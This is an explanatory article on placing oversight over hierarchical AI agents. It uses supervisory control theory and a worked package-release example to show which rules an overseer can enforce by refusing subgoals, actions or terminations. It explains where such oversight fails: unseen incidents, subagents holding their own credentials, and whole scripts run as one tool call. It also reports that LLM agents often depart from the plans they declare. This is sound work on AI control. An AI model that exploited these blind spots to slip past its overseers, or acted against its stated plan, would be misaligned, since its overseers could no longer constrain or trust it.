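# Where to place oversight in hierarchical agents: subgoals, primitive actions or termination

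## Hierarchical agents and the three points where an overseer can intervene

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions at two levels. At the upper level, it chooses a subgoal, an intermediate task such as "release the new version of this package". At the lower level, it carries out the subgoal through primitive actions, the smallest steps it can take, such as one tool call for a software agent or one motor command for a robot. When the subgoal ends, through success, failure, a time limit or an interruption, the agent returns to the upper level and chooses the next one.

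To keep a hierarchical agent within a rule, an overseer, whether a person or a program, can constrain the choice of subgoal, each primitive action, or when a subgoal stops. Where to place the check matters more now that users see less of the agent's intermediate steps. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveys 22 systems built on large language models (LLMs). Products sold as "copilots" mostly let the user check the result of each action, while coding agents show the user only the final result.

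### Options

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the standard description of a subgoal-like behaviour is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined it on top of a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step choice. At each time step the agent perceives a state and picks a primitive action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. An option consists of three things:

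- an initiation set I, the states in which the option can start;
- a policy π, which gives the probability π(s, a) of taking primitive action a in state s while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability β(s) that the option ends on reaching state s.

When an option starts in a state in I, the agent draws an action from π, the environment moves to a new state s, and the option ends there with probability β(s). If it does not end, the agent draws another action from π, and so on. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option ends when the door is open. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, β could equal 1 both on docking and wherever the charger is out of sight, so that one rule covers success and failure. A rule that depends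 only on the current state cannot count steps, so to allow time limits, Sutton and colleagues also let policies and termination conditions depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

A primitive action is an option with β(s) = 1 in every state, so it lasts exactly one step. A single upper-level policy can therefore choose among both long and short behaviours. The chosen option keeps control until it terminates, so the upper level makes decisions at irregular intervals, as Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.

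The most important fact about options for oversight is that the upper level decides nothing while an option runs, so an overseer attached to that level has no decision to refuse until the option ends, however long it lasts. Sutton and colleagues also studied interrupting an option when a better one becomes available, which is one way around this. What the agent does next also depends on which option is running, not only on the current state, because two options can pass through the same state on their way to different outcomes.

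Older theory treated a temporally extended action as an indivisible unit with a known result. Options are also units, but the designer can look inside them. The same run is therefore both a short sequence of options and a long sequence of primitive actions, so an overseer can choose the level at which to intervene.

### Planners and executors

As Weber describes it, a language model cannot act by itself. It produces text, and when that text is a tool call, the surrounding system executes the call with its own function code and credentials. Any action an LLM agent takes in the world therefore passes through ordinary software, which could also block it.

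Several arrangements put a hierarchy on top of this. In the planner-executor architecture, a planner writes a plan, executors carry out the subtasks and report back, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until the result is good enough. In an orchestrator-worker system, a central agent splits the task among specialised workers, without the rounds of revision. In a reason-and-act loop, one agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it judges the task complete; if its tools include subagents, the loop is hierarchical too. The coding agents of four major providers all have this last form. Real systems don't always keep planning and execution separate. In the Research feature built by the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent plans and delegates, but its subagents evaluate what they find and reformulate their own search queries, so they make many of the decisions themselves.

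*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) represents a web agent's plan as a list of subgoals, P = [g₁, g₂, …, gₙ]. The executor turns each subgoal into a sequence of low-level actions such as clicks and searches.

Designs differ in how a subgoal ends. In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestration system, the executor's prompt tells it to do exactly one subtask and either put the answer in a box and stop, or put the reason for failure there. The language model therefore decides when the subgoal ends. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) leaves much less to the model. Execution stops on success, on a failure in the environment, after too many invalid actions or too little progress, after 60 planned steps, or after 1,000 tokens of text. The executor in *RunAgent* (2026) moves on to the next step after a success or a maximum number of trials, so a step can end with its work undone. An overseer may be told that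 a subgoal has ended but not whether it succeeded.

These agents fit the definition of an option fairly well. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an LLM agent as an option. The goal g is a description in words, the initiation set contains every state, the policy is the model itself, LLM(a | s, g), and the option terminates when the model emits its end-of-output token. *HiPER* (2026) uses the same framework to train LLM agents, with a subgoal as the high-level option and a low-level action at each turn. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) uses it for robots, with subgoals like "pick up spoon". Because the initiation set in the first paper contains every state, nothing in such an agent limits where a subgoal may begin, so any limit has to come from outside.

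The analogy is imperfect, though, because a language model executor receives its plan as text and may do something else, whereas an option's policy is by definition what runs.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often language models follow the plans they write. They had three models write a plan and then act in a generic reason-and-act loop with the plan in view. A model counted as following its plan if all the checkable steps appeared in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. The models followed their plans in 22% to 27% of runs on simulated household tasks, 12% to 25% on software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 42% to 68% on the web benchmark WebArena. On the household tasks, they followed plans of four or five steps 37% to 50% of the time, but plans of six or seven steps only 5%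 to 21% of the time.

Some of that decline occurs because a longer plan has more steps to miss. The percentages are also uncertain, because the script that matched plans to actions agreed only modestly with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though the annotators agreed with each other hardly better, at 0.35. When a program dispatched the plan's steps itself, the order was guaranteed. The evidence therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that approving a plan does not constrain the actions unless the surrounding system takes the executor through the plan step by step.

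### Three placements and one question

A placement is a choice of which events the overseer may constrain.

When oversight is placed at the start of subgoals, the overseer approves or refuses each proposed subgoal before any tool runs. The overseer makes few such decisions, and each covers a whole stretch of behaviour. Ascari and colleagues motivate this placement with the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. The acceleration may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red, and a check limited to the next step will allow it.

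An overseer that checks primitive actions decides whether to allow each tool call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) argues that this is the natural place for oversight because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, and irreversible damage arises there.

An overseer that intervenes at termination constrains when a running subgoal ends. The options framework allows this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fixed rules, learned durations, thresholds and event-triggered conditions among the termination rules in use, and an overseer's signal could serve as the triggering event.

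Researchers have not agreed on which of these to prefer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts the checks by whether they come before, during or after execution. It finds that monitoring during execution is the most mature way to enforce a rule, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Enforcing safety over whole plans instead of single actions is among the open problems it ranks highest.

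The question is therefore which placement lets a supervisor enforce a given specification of allowed behavior in every run, without stranding the agent partway or refusing more than necessary. A method that only makes violations rarer doesn't meet this requirement, though it may still be well worth having.

### Plants, supervisors and specifications

The words "supervisor" and "specification" come from supervisory control theory, which gives each part of that question an exact meaning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987) founded the theory in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall an anonymous reviewer who declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the 1987 paper.

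The theory describes a system only by its events and their order. Two years later Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrated this with a factory machine that is idle, working or down. The machine starts work, then either finishes and goes idle or breaks down and waits for repair. One possible run is the event sequence start, finish, start, break down, repair. The model does not include how long each stage lasts.

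The system under control is called the plant. Mathematically, it is the set L of all event sequences the system can generate, including the beginnings of longer sequences. For a hierarchical agent, the plant is the agent together with its tools and environment, and a sequence mixes subgoal starts, tool calls, terminations and events from the environment. Some sequences count as completed tasks. For the machine, these are the sequences that leave it idle. The system can continue after completing a task, just as the machine can start work again. A plant is nonblocking if every sequence it can generate can be extended to a completed one.

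The theory calls an event controllable if a supervisor can refuse it and uncontrollable otherwise. Ramadge and Wonham give machine breakdowns and packets lost in a communication channel as examples of uncontrollable events. A supervisor is a function f that takes the history w of events so far and returns f(w), the set of events it permits next. That set must always include every uncontrollable event. After the history w, an event can occur if the plant can produce it at that point and f(w) contains it.

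A supervisor of this kind can only block events, not cause them. Wonham and colleagues explain that the name distinguishes it from a "controller", which in ordinary usage forces events to happen. The basic theory also assumes that the supervisor sees every event, which is often untrue for real agents.

The specification is the set of event sequences that the designer allows. A supervisor enforces it if the supervised plant cannot generate any sequence outside it, whichever uncontrollable events occur. The supervisor also keeps the agent from getting stuck if the supervised plant is nonblocking, meaning that a run can still finish from every point it can reach. A supervisor is maximally permissive if it disables no more than it must. The theory needs this requirement because a supervisor that disables everything it can will often satisfy the specification trivially. Whether a suitable supervisor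 exists depends on a property that Ramadge and Wonham named controllability, which means roughly that no uncontrollable event can lead from an allowed history to a forbidden one.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies this scheme to language-model agents almost unchanged. The model proposes a tool call, and software between the model and the tools executes it only if a supervisor permits it and a validator accepts its arguments. Tool results and human decisions are uncontrollable, because nobody can refuse a result that has already come back. One difference is that an LLM agent receives a refusal as an error message and may try again, whereas in the classical theory a disabled event does not occur. A second attempt is harmless if the supervisor also refuses it, but an agent that keeps retrying refused calls gets no closer to finishing, which the event model alone does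 not show.

### The release example

A small plant makes the three placements easy to compare. In it, a software agent has the subgoal of releasing a new version of a package. The agent uploads the files to a staging server, publishes them, and is done. After the upload, an incident may occur, such as a security scan finding a leaked password in the files. The agent can then abort the release or publish anyway. The plant has nine states, numbered 0 to 8, and a run begins in state 0.

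| From state | Event | To state | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1 | subgoal start |
| 1 | upload | 2 | primitive action |
| 2 | publish | 3 | primitive action |
| 3 | done | 4 | termination, uncontrollable |
| 2 | incident | 5 | outside event, uncontrollable |
| 5 | abort | 7 | termination |
| 5 | publish | 6 | primitive action |
| 6 | done | 8 | termination, uncontrollable |

States 0, 4, 7 and 8 count as finished. In state 0 the agent has not begun, in 4 it has completed a clean release, in 7 it has cancelled the release, and in 8 it has released files that should not have gone out. Without an overseer, the plant is nonblocking, since every state has a path to one of these four.

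Publishing after an incident is never allowed, so states 6 and 8 are forbidden. Each state in this plant can be reached by only one path and so stands for exactly one history. The specification consists of the seven allowed histories out of nine. The forbidden history that ends in state 6 is start, upload, incident, publish. The event "publish" is allowed in state 2 but forbidden in state 5, and the only difference between the two histories is the incident.

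No supervisor can refuse "incident" or "done", because it cannot control whether the files contain a leaked password, and the release completes on its own once the files are public. An overseer of subgoal starts can therefore refuse only "start", while an overseer of primitive actions can refuse "upload" and "publish". The only termination an overseer can refuse is "abort", though an overseer placed there might prefer the power to force it, which the basic theory does not cover. Wherever the overseer is placed, it must keep every run out of states 6 and 8, leave a way to finish from every state a run can still reach, and permit everything else.

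## What an overseer can guarantee by refusing events

In the release example, an overseer that can refuse "publish" can stop the agent after an incident, but one that can refuse only "start" must decide before the upload, when nobody can know whether an incident will follow. Ramadge and Wonham's controllability test generalizes this reasoning.

### Controllability

As before, L is the set of event sequences the plant can generate. Let K be the specification, K̄ the set K together with every beginning of a sequence in K, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

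K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

This holds exactly when, for every history w in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u that the plant can generate after w, the longer history wu is also in K̄. The probability of u doesn't matter because the guarantee has to hold in every run, so K fails even if the only event that violates the condition almost never happens.

The placement affects whether a rule passes because it determines which events are uncontrollable. Let K be the set of the seven allowed histories of the release plant. K is controllable for an overseer of primitive actions, because only "publish" leads out of K and this overseer can refuse it. K fails the test for an overseer of subgoal starts, for which "publish" is uncontrollable (in Σᵤ), and also for an overseer that can refuse only "abort".

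Ramadge and Wonham proved that, if the supervisor sees every event, controllability is what it takes for a supervisor to exist. Their theorem has one version for safety alone and another that also covers finishing:

- Let K be a nonempty part of L that contains every beginning of its own sequences. A supervisor under which the plant generates exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable.
- Let Lₘ be the set of sequences that count as completed tasks, and K a nonempty part of Lₘ. A nonblocking supervisor under which the agent can complete exactly the tasks in K exists if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

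To see why controllability is necessary, suppose an uncontrollable event leads from some history w in K̄ to a history outside it. Any supervisor that lets the plant reach w must also permit that event, so it cannot keep the plant inside K̄. If K is controllable, a supervisor can keep the plant inside K̄ by refusing, after each history in K̄, the controllable events that would lead out of it and permitting everything else. Uncontrollable events cannot lead out, by assumption, so the run stays inside K̄ after every event. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) gives a formula for this supervisor.

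The condition K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K is needed because this kind of supervisor cannot change which histories count as finished in the plant. Suppose a designer wanted only a clean release to count as a completed task. The condition would fail because the empty history is a beginning of that release and already belongs to Lₘ, since state 0 counts as finished. Komenda and Masopust (2022) explain in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* that the condition is unnecessary if the supervisor may apply its own list of completed tasks.

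The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's goals. The plant contains everything the agent could do, and the supervisor must handle all of it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, which supervises language-model agents through Petri nets, can therefore bound the actions of an agent that an attacker has hijacked, although it does not prevent the hijacking.

### The largest controllable part of a rule

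If a rule fails the test, the overseer has to forbid more than the rule itself does. Liu and colleagues give a small example with a robot that must reach a goal without entering a danger zone. At two places, an uncontrollable disturbance, d, may move the robot. The three safe routes are a-c-b, a-d-f and b-c-f. But if d occurs after a and then c, it carries the robot into the danger zone. The overseer therefore has to refuse c immediately after a, which rules out the safe route a-c-b but leaves the other two available.

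There is always a single best way to cut a rule down like this, which is to keep its largest controllable part. Combining any number of controllable parts of K gives another controllable part, because every history in the combination is the beginning of a sequence in one of the parts, and an uncontrollable event keeps it inside that part. Combining all of them therefore gives the largest one, which the literature calls the supremal controllable sublanguage. With the plant's own list of completed tasks, K must also satisfy K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K, and the largest controllable part then satisfies this condition too.

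This largest part defines the maximally permissive supervisor, so the designer never has to choose between supervisors that allow different safe runs. Ramadge and Wonham caution that this doesn't hold everywhere in control theory and fails in extensions of their model with communication delays or simultaneous events. The largest part can also be empty, in which case no supervisor meets the specification.

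### Computing it backwards

If a plant has finitely many states, a program can find the largest controllable part by deleting states. This version assumes, as in the release example, that each state is either allowed or forbidden.

1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Work backwards from the finished states to find every state from which a run can still finish. Delete the rest.
3. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. Repeat this until there are no more.
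4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the initial state has been deleted, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor refuses exactly those controllable events that lead to deleted states. The two kinds of deletion must alternate because each can make the other necessary. Deleting a state from which uncontrollable events can lead to danger may cut another state off from its only way to finish. Deleting that second state may then leave a third state with an uncontrollable event that leads to the second.

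Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, point out why the procedure never has to restore a state. A controllable part of a controllable part is itself controllable, so the program can cut in stages. (They show that this convenience disappears when the supervisor can also force events.)

The procedure must end because every round deletes at least one state. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) describes a version that needs at most as many rounds as the specification's automaton has states. Plants with several components are difficult to handle because the components' state counts multiply. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have about ten million states together.

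The supervisor can be much smaller than the plant. Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The joint plant has 25 states, but a supervisor with two states is enough. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in. If the mouse leaves first, it may visit only rooms from which it can get back. Small supervisors are easier for a person to check. However, Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that finding a supervisor is easy when it sees every event, but becomes intractable when the supervisor must have as few states as possible.

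### The release example solved

The answer for the release agent depends on what the overseer can refuse and on whether the agent has an abort action at all.

| Events the overseer can refuse | Does "abort" exist? | Best safe and nonblocking result |
|---|---|---|
| start | yes or no | the agent never begins a release |
| upload, publish | no | none, though safety alone is achievable |
| start, upload, publish | no | the agent never begins a release |
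| upload, publish | yes | every clean release survives |
| abort | yes | none, and even safety is out of reach |

The first overseer can refuse only "start". Step 1 deletes states 6 and 8. The agent can still finish from every remaining state, so step 2 deletes nothing. Step 3 deletes state 5 because the agent may publish there, then state 2 because an incident leads from it to 5, then state 1 because the upload leads from it to 2. State 0 stays because the overseer can refuse "start". The result is safe and nonblocking in the formal sense, because an agent that has not begun counts as finished. But the agent never deploys anything, and "abort" doesn't help because this overseer cannot make the agent choose it.

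Suppose the overseer can refuse "upload" and "publish", but the agent has no way to abort. The overseer can keep the run safe by refusing "publish" after an incident, but the run then stops in state 5 with the files on the staging server and no way to finish. The computation shows that no supervisor can avoid this. With states 6 and 8 gone, state 5 has no way to finish, so step 2 deletes it. State 2 is deleted next because the overseer cannot refuse the incident. In the next round, state 1 is deleted because it has lost its only way forward, and state 0 is deleted because this overseer cannot refuse "start".

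If the overseer can also refuse "start", state 0 remains, but only because the agent never leaves it. Every upload could lead to an incident that leaves the run stuck, so a nonblocking supervisor has to forbid every release. A designer might well prefer an overseer that allows clean releases and occasionally leaves a stuck run for a person to resolve.

Whether a supervisor is nonblocking also depends on which states the designer counts as "finished". *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) describes a model's marked states as those the designer considers good or desired, and its printer model marks "working" as well as "idle". If the designer of the release agent marked state 5 as an acceptable place to wait for a person, refusing "publish" there would be enough for a nonblocking supervisor, even without "abort". Somebody would still have to deal with the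 waiting release, because marking the state changes only the model.

With "abort" available, the computation deletes only states 6 and 8. State 5 has a safe way to finish, and it leads to danger only through "publish", which the overseer can refuse. The supervisor refuses "publish" after an incident and permits everything else. All seven allowed histories remain, including every clean release. In this example, giving the agent a safe way to stop helps more than letting the overseer refuse another event.

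An overseer that can refuse only "abort" is in the weakest position. The agent can start, upload, run into an incident and publish, and the overseer cannot refuse any of those events.

### What refusals cannot bring about

A nonblocking supervisor guarantees that the agent can finish, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will. After an incident, the release agent may never abort, and the supervisor would have to force events, a stronger power than refusing them, to make it do so. The robot of Liu and colleagues shows how weak the property can be. After the robot's first move, a, the supervisor refuses both of the moves it can refuse. The plant is still nonblocking, even though the robot can then reach the goal only if the disturbance happens to push it.

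Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) derives a similar limit in a different way, for computer security programs that watch a system and stop it before it violates a policy. Such a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

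Being a safety property is necessary but insufficient, as Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), showed by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only watch. They compare two policies:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must answer every request within three time units.

The login rule and the deadline are both safety properties. A monitor can enforce the login rule by blocking a login until enough time has passed, but it cannot enforce the deadline, because a tick of the clock breaks it and the monitor cannot block a tick. In general, a policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can prevent. For safety properties, this condition amounts to controllability. An overseer that can only refuse events therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "cancel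 the release within ten minutes of an incident".

Rollback rules have the same weakness. Basin and colleagues consider a policy that requires the system, after a failure, to undo its earlier steps in reverse order before continuing. A second failure during the undoing breaks the rule, so a monitor can enforce the policy only if it can prevent failures. The practical remedy is to write the rule so that it allows another failure during the rollback.

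### Refusing actions compared with refusing subgoals

In the release example, an overseer of actions can prevent bad releases while allowing clean ones, but an overseer of subgoal starts must forbid both. More generally, if subgoals affect the world only through primitive actions, an overseer who can refuse those actions can enforce any safety rule about the outside world that an overseer of subgoals can enforce, without forbidding any run that the subgoal overseer would allow.

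The argument needs some care about what "only through primitive actions" means. Define the world history of a run as the sequence left after deleting its subgoal starts and terminations. It contains the primitive actions and the outside events, such as incidents and tool results. The assumptions are:

- The limit is a safety rule that concerns world histories alone.
- Starting or ending a subgoal changes nothing outside the agent, so which outside events can happen next depends only on the world history.
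- The overseer of actions sees the world history and can refuse every primitive action.

Suppose f is an overseer who refuses only subgoals and keeps every run within the limit. Let V be the set of world histories that can occur under f. Define an overseer g who refuses only actions. After a world history w, g permits an action a exactly when wa is in V.

Under g, the world history never leaves V. It begins empty, and the empty history is in V. Suppose it has reached some w in V, and consider the next event:

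- If it is a subgoal start or a termination, w stays as it was.
- If it is a primitive action a, then g permitted it, so wa is in V.
- If it is an outside event u, then u is possible after w whichever subgoals led there. Some run under f also has the world history w, u can follow in that run too, and f cannot refuse it. So wu is in V.

g enforces the limit because every history in V respects it. g also allows every run that f allows, because each action in such a run leads from one history in V to another.

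The advantage covers only safety, since g may leave the agent stuck where f did not. In the release plant without "abort", suppose f refuses every start. The only world history under f is then the empty one, so g refuses every upload. Both overseers prevent bad releases, but under f the agent never begins and counts as finished, while under g it begins a release and then gets stuck in state 1 with no permitted action. The difference arises because an agent that is refused a subgoal stays at the upper level, where it may have other subgoals to choose from, while one that is refused an action is already in the middle of a subgoal that may offer no alternative. The problem disappears if the agent can always end a running subgoal and ending it counts as finishing.

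Even for safety rules, an overseer of subgoals can't always match what an overseer of actions achieves, because it must treat two runs with the same subgoal starts alike. For example, "start, upload, publish" and "start, upload, incident, publish" both begin with the same subgoal start, and the overseer of subgoals has nothing to refuse after that, so it can only allow both runs or neither. An overseer of actions can allow the first run and stop the second by refusing its last step, "publish".

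The argument applies in practice only as far as its assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* starts from much the same premise about tool calls by language-model agents. The premise fails if starting a subgoal has effects of its own, for example if it launches a subagent that holds its own credentials and makes calls the overseer never sees. It also fails if one tool call runs a whole script, because the overseer can then refuse the script but not individual steps inside it.

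The event names must also be specific enough to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, the Petri-net supervisor doesn't check whether the arguments of a permitted action are malicious. If uploading harmless files and uploading stolen ones are the same event, a supervisor that observes only events must treat them alike.

Some rules, such as "begin at most one release a day", apply to subgoals themselves. An overseer that can refuse only actions cannot enforce such a rule, because it cannot refuse the start of a subgoal.

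### Adding refusable events

The overseer doesn't have to choose one placement, since it can refuse events of several kinds. Being able to refuse more events never weakens the best guarantee, because the overseer doesn't have to refuse them. If the set of refusable events grows, the set of uncontrollable events shrinks from Σᵤ to Σᵤ′. If K̄Σᵤ ∩ L lies inside K̄, so does K̄Σᵤ′ ∩ L, because it contains no new histories. Every part of the specification that was controllable before is therefore still controllable, and the largest controllable part stays the same or grows. Reniers and Cai note that every specification is controllable if there are no uncontrollable events.

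Letting an overseer refuse more events may not improve the guarantee. In the release plant with "abort", an overseer that can refuse "upload" and "publish" already preserves every allowed history, so letting it refuse "start" as well adds nothing. Without "abort", there is no solution unless the overseer can also refuse "start", and the solution is then an agent that never begins.

This result covers one supervisor with more powers. It doesn't cover two supervisors that run side by side, each designed for its own rule, where an event can occur only if both permit it. Ramadge and Wonham showed that such a pair can block even when each supervisor is nonblocking alone.

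In the release plant, for example, suppose an overseer of actions refuses "publish" after an incident, and an overseer of terminations refuses "abort" because of a rule that nobody may withdraw files after uploading them. With only the action overseer, the agent can finish by aborting, and with only the termination overseer, it can finish by publishing, which leads to state 8 and counts as finished in the plant. With both overseers, the agent is stuck in state 5.

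Ramadge and Wonham's condition for avoiding this is that any beginning shared by the two sets of permitted completed tasks must lead to a completed task that is in both sets. Here both sets contain tasks that begin "start, upload, incident", but they have no completed task with that beginning in common. A designer who puts overseers at several levels therefore has to check the combination for blocking, even after checking each overseer separately. This kind of conflict cannot arise when the rules concern only safety and don't require tasks to finish.

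## What an overseer has to see

In the release example, an overseer that can refuse "publish" preserves every clean release, but only if it learns of an incident before the agent publishes. In the basic theory it always does, because the supervisor sees every event. Real overseers miss some events. A security scanner might send its findings only to the agent, or the overseer's log might record each tool call without its result.

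### Histories that look the same

An event is observable if the supervisor can see it and unobservable otherwise. For a history w, let P(w) be w with its unobservable events deleted. The supervisor sees only P(w), so it must make the same decision after any two histories with the same P(w).

That does no harm if the same decision is right for both. The specification K is observable if, for all histories s and s′ in K̄ with P(s) = P(s′), and for every controllable event e that the plant can generate after both,

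se ∈ K̄ exactly when s′e ∈ K̄.

The definition compares only histories inside K̄ because a working supervisor prevents all others. It leaves out uncontrollable events because the supervisor has no decision to make about them.

Lin and Wonham published the matching existence theorem in 1988, as did Cieslak and colleagues. In Ramadge and Wonham's version, K is a nonempty part of L that contains every beginning of its sequences. There is a supervisor that sees only P(w) and under which the plant generates exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. If the supervisor must also leave the agent a way to finish, K has to satisfy K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K as well, as under full observation. Neither property implies the other, as Tong and Cai (2026) point out in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, so a designer has to check both controllability and observability.

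Observability is necessary because a supervisor must act the same way after histories it cannot tell apart. Suppose the specification K allows event e after history s but forbids it after s′, and the supervisor cannot distinguish s from s′. Permitting e lets the plant leave K̄ after s′, while disabling e prevents the plant from generating se, so the supervisor cannot achieve exactly K.

Conversely, suppose K is controllable and observable. After seeing o, the supervisor permits every uncontrollable event. It also permits a controllable event e if se is in K̄ for at least one history s in K̄ that looks like o. Observability then ensures that e is safe after every other history in K̄ that looks like o.

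Control engineers usually associate "observability" with Rudolf Kálmán, who introduced it for linear systems to mean that someone can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Wonham and colleagues describe this as a property of the plant and its sensors. In supervisory control, observability also depends on the rule being enforced, so the same sensors can be good enough for one rule and too poor for another. For example, an overseer that cannot see incidents can still enforce "never publish before uploading", even though it often won't know which state the release is in.

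### The release agent with a hidden incident

Suppose the overseer sees everything in the release plant except "incident". It then can't distinguish the history "start, upload" from "start, upload, incident". Publishing is allowed after the first and forbidden after the second, so the specification isn't observable. The overseer cannot prevent the incident, so it can rule out a bad release only by refusing "publish" every time.

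| Events the overseer can refuse | Overseer sees the incident | Overseer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| start | the agent never begins a release | the agent never begins a release |
| upload, publish | every clean release survives | no release survives |
| abort | safety is out of reach | safety is out of reach |

The table assumes that the agent can abort after an incident. Hiding the incident from the overseer of actions removes its entire advantage. Hiding it does not affect the overseer of subgoal starts, which makes its only decision before the incident could happen.

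The supervisor that always refuses "publish" is still formally nonblocking, but after a clean upload the agent can reach a finished state only if an incident occurs and it aborts. Anyone building this system would also let the agent abort from state 2.

Looking at the log afterwards doesn't help either, because a bad release and a clean one both leave the record "start, upload, publish, done". *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem as diagnosability. A system is diagnosable if the visible events reveal every hidden fault within some finite number of steps after it happens. It is prognosable if they reveal every fault before it happens, which is a stronger property. An overseer meant to prevent harm needs something in between. It doesn't have to predict the incident, but it has to detect it before the agent's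 next chance to publish, and a diagnosable system might reveal it only later.

The remedy is to show the overseer the right event, for example by having the scanner report to it directly. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives a warehouse example in which two cars use the same line of four tracks and must never be on the same one of the first three. With sensors where cars enter the first and fourth tracks, a supervisor needs only one traffic light, at the first track. When Su moves the second sensor from the fourth track to the third, the computation returns an empty solution. There are still two sensors, but the supervisor can no longer tell when the first car has left the third track, so it can never let the second car onto it.

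### Why there may be no best supervisor

When a rule fails the controllability test, the designer can use its largest controllable part instead, but a rule that fails the observability test may have no largest observable part.

An agent can open a test database or a live one, then delete rows from the one it opened. It must never delete rows from the live database. The overseer can refuse any of these events, but its log shows only deletions. It can refuse an event without seeing it, just as an administrator can withdraw the live password without learning whether the agent would have used it. Every state counts as finished, so safety is the only requirement.

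The overseer has two sensible policies:

- Refuse "open live" and permit "delete". The agent can clean up the test data but cannot read the live data.
- Permit both databases and refuse "delete". The agent can read everything but cannot clean up anything.

Each policy produces an observable set of histories, but the union of the two sets is not observable. The union allows "delete" after "open test" but not after "open live", and the overseer cannot tell those two histories apart. Neither policy can be extended to allow more histories and remain both safe and achievable, so the designer has to choose between them, with no mathematical reason to prefer one.

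*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* calls ordinary observability "myopic" for this reason. The check on the first policy leaves out "open live" because that policy never allows it. Once the second policy allows it again, the first policy's permission to delete is no longer safe.

The usual repair is a stricter condition called normality. K is normal if

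K̄ = P⁻¹(P(K̄)) ∩ L,

where P⁻¹ gives all the sequences that have a certain appearance. In words, if K̄ contains a history, it contains every history of the plant that looks the same. A normal set therefore consists of whole groups of look-alikes. Combining several such sets gives another one, so a largest normal part always exists, and likewise a largest part that is both normal and controllable.

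In the database example, the empty history, "open test" and "open live" form one group, and the two deletions form another. The second group contains a forbidden history, so the largest normal part is the policy that refuses "delete". Normality rules out the other policy because it prevents a supervisor from refusing events that the supervisor cannot see. Wonham and colleagues regard this restriction as normality's main shortcoming, and note that the normal solution can be empty when an observable one is not.

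*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* proposes a compromise that fixes one larger set of histories in advance and checks look-alikes across all of it, whichever policy is being tested. This guarantees that a largest solution exists, and the supervisor may still refuse events it cannot see. In the database example, the compromise selects the same policy as normality if the fixed set contains all the allowed histories, but in general it permits more than normality does.

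An overseer that checks tool calls has a best policy if it sits between the model and its tools, because it then sees every call it blocks. A result in Su's slides implies that requiring normality adds no restriction when the supervisor sees every event it can refuse. In the release plant, the best policy is to refuse every "publish", so even a best policy can forbid all useful work.

Computation is a harder obstacle. A program can check in polynomial time whether a given rule is observable, but Wonham and colleagues report that no program can construct the supervisor in polynomial time, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ. Tong and Cai show that when a supervisor forces events instead of refusing them, each forcing decision must still suit every history that looks the same to the supervisor, and a best supervisor may still not exist.

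### What the start of a subgoal reveals

The argument that an overseer of actions can enforce any safety rule that an overseer of subgoals can enforce holds only if the overseer of actions sees the whole world history.

Suppose the database agent has three subgoals: clean up the test data, write a report on the live data, and clean up the live data. An overseer of subgoals can refuse the third and permit the other two. To stop the live cleanup, an overseer of actions whose log shows only deletions has to give up either the test cleanup or the live report, as before. The subgoal's name identifies which database the agent is going to open, the one fact missing from the log.

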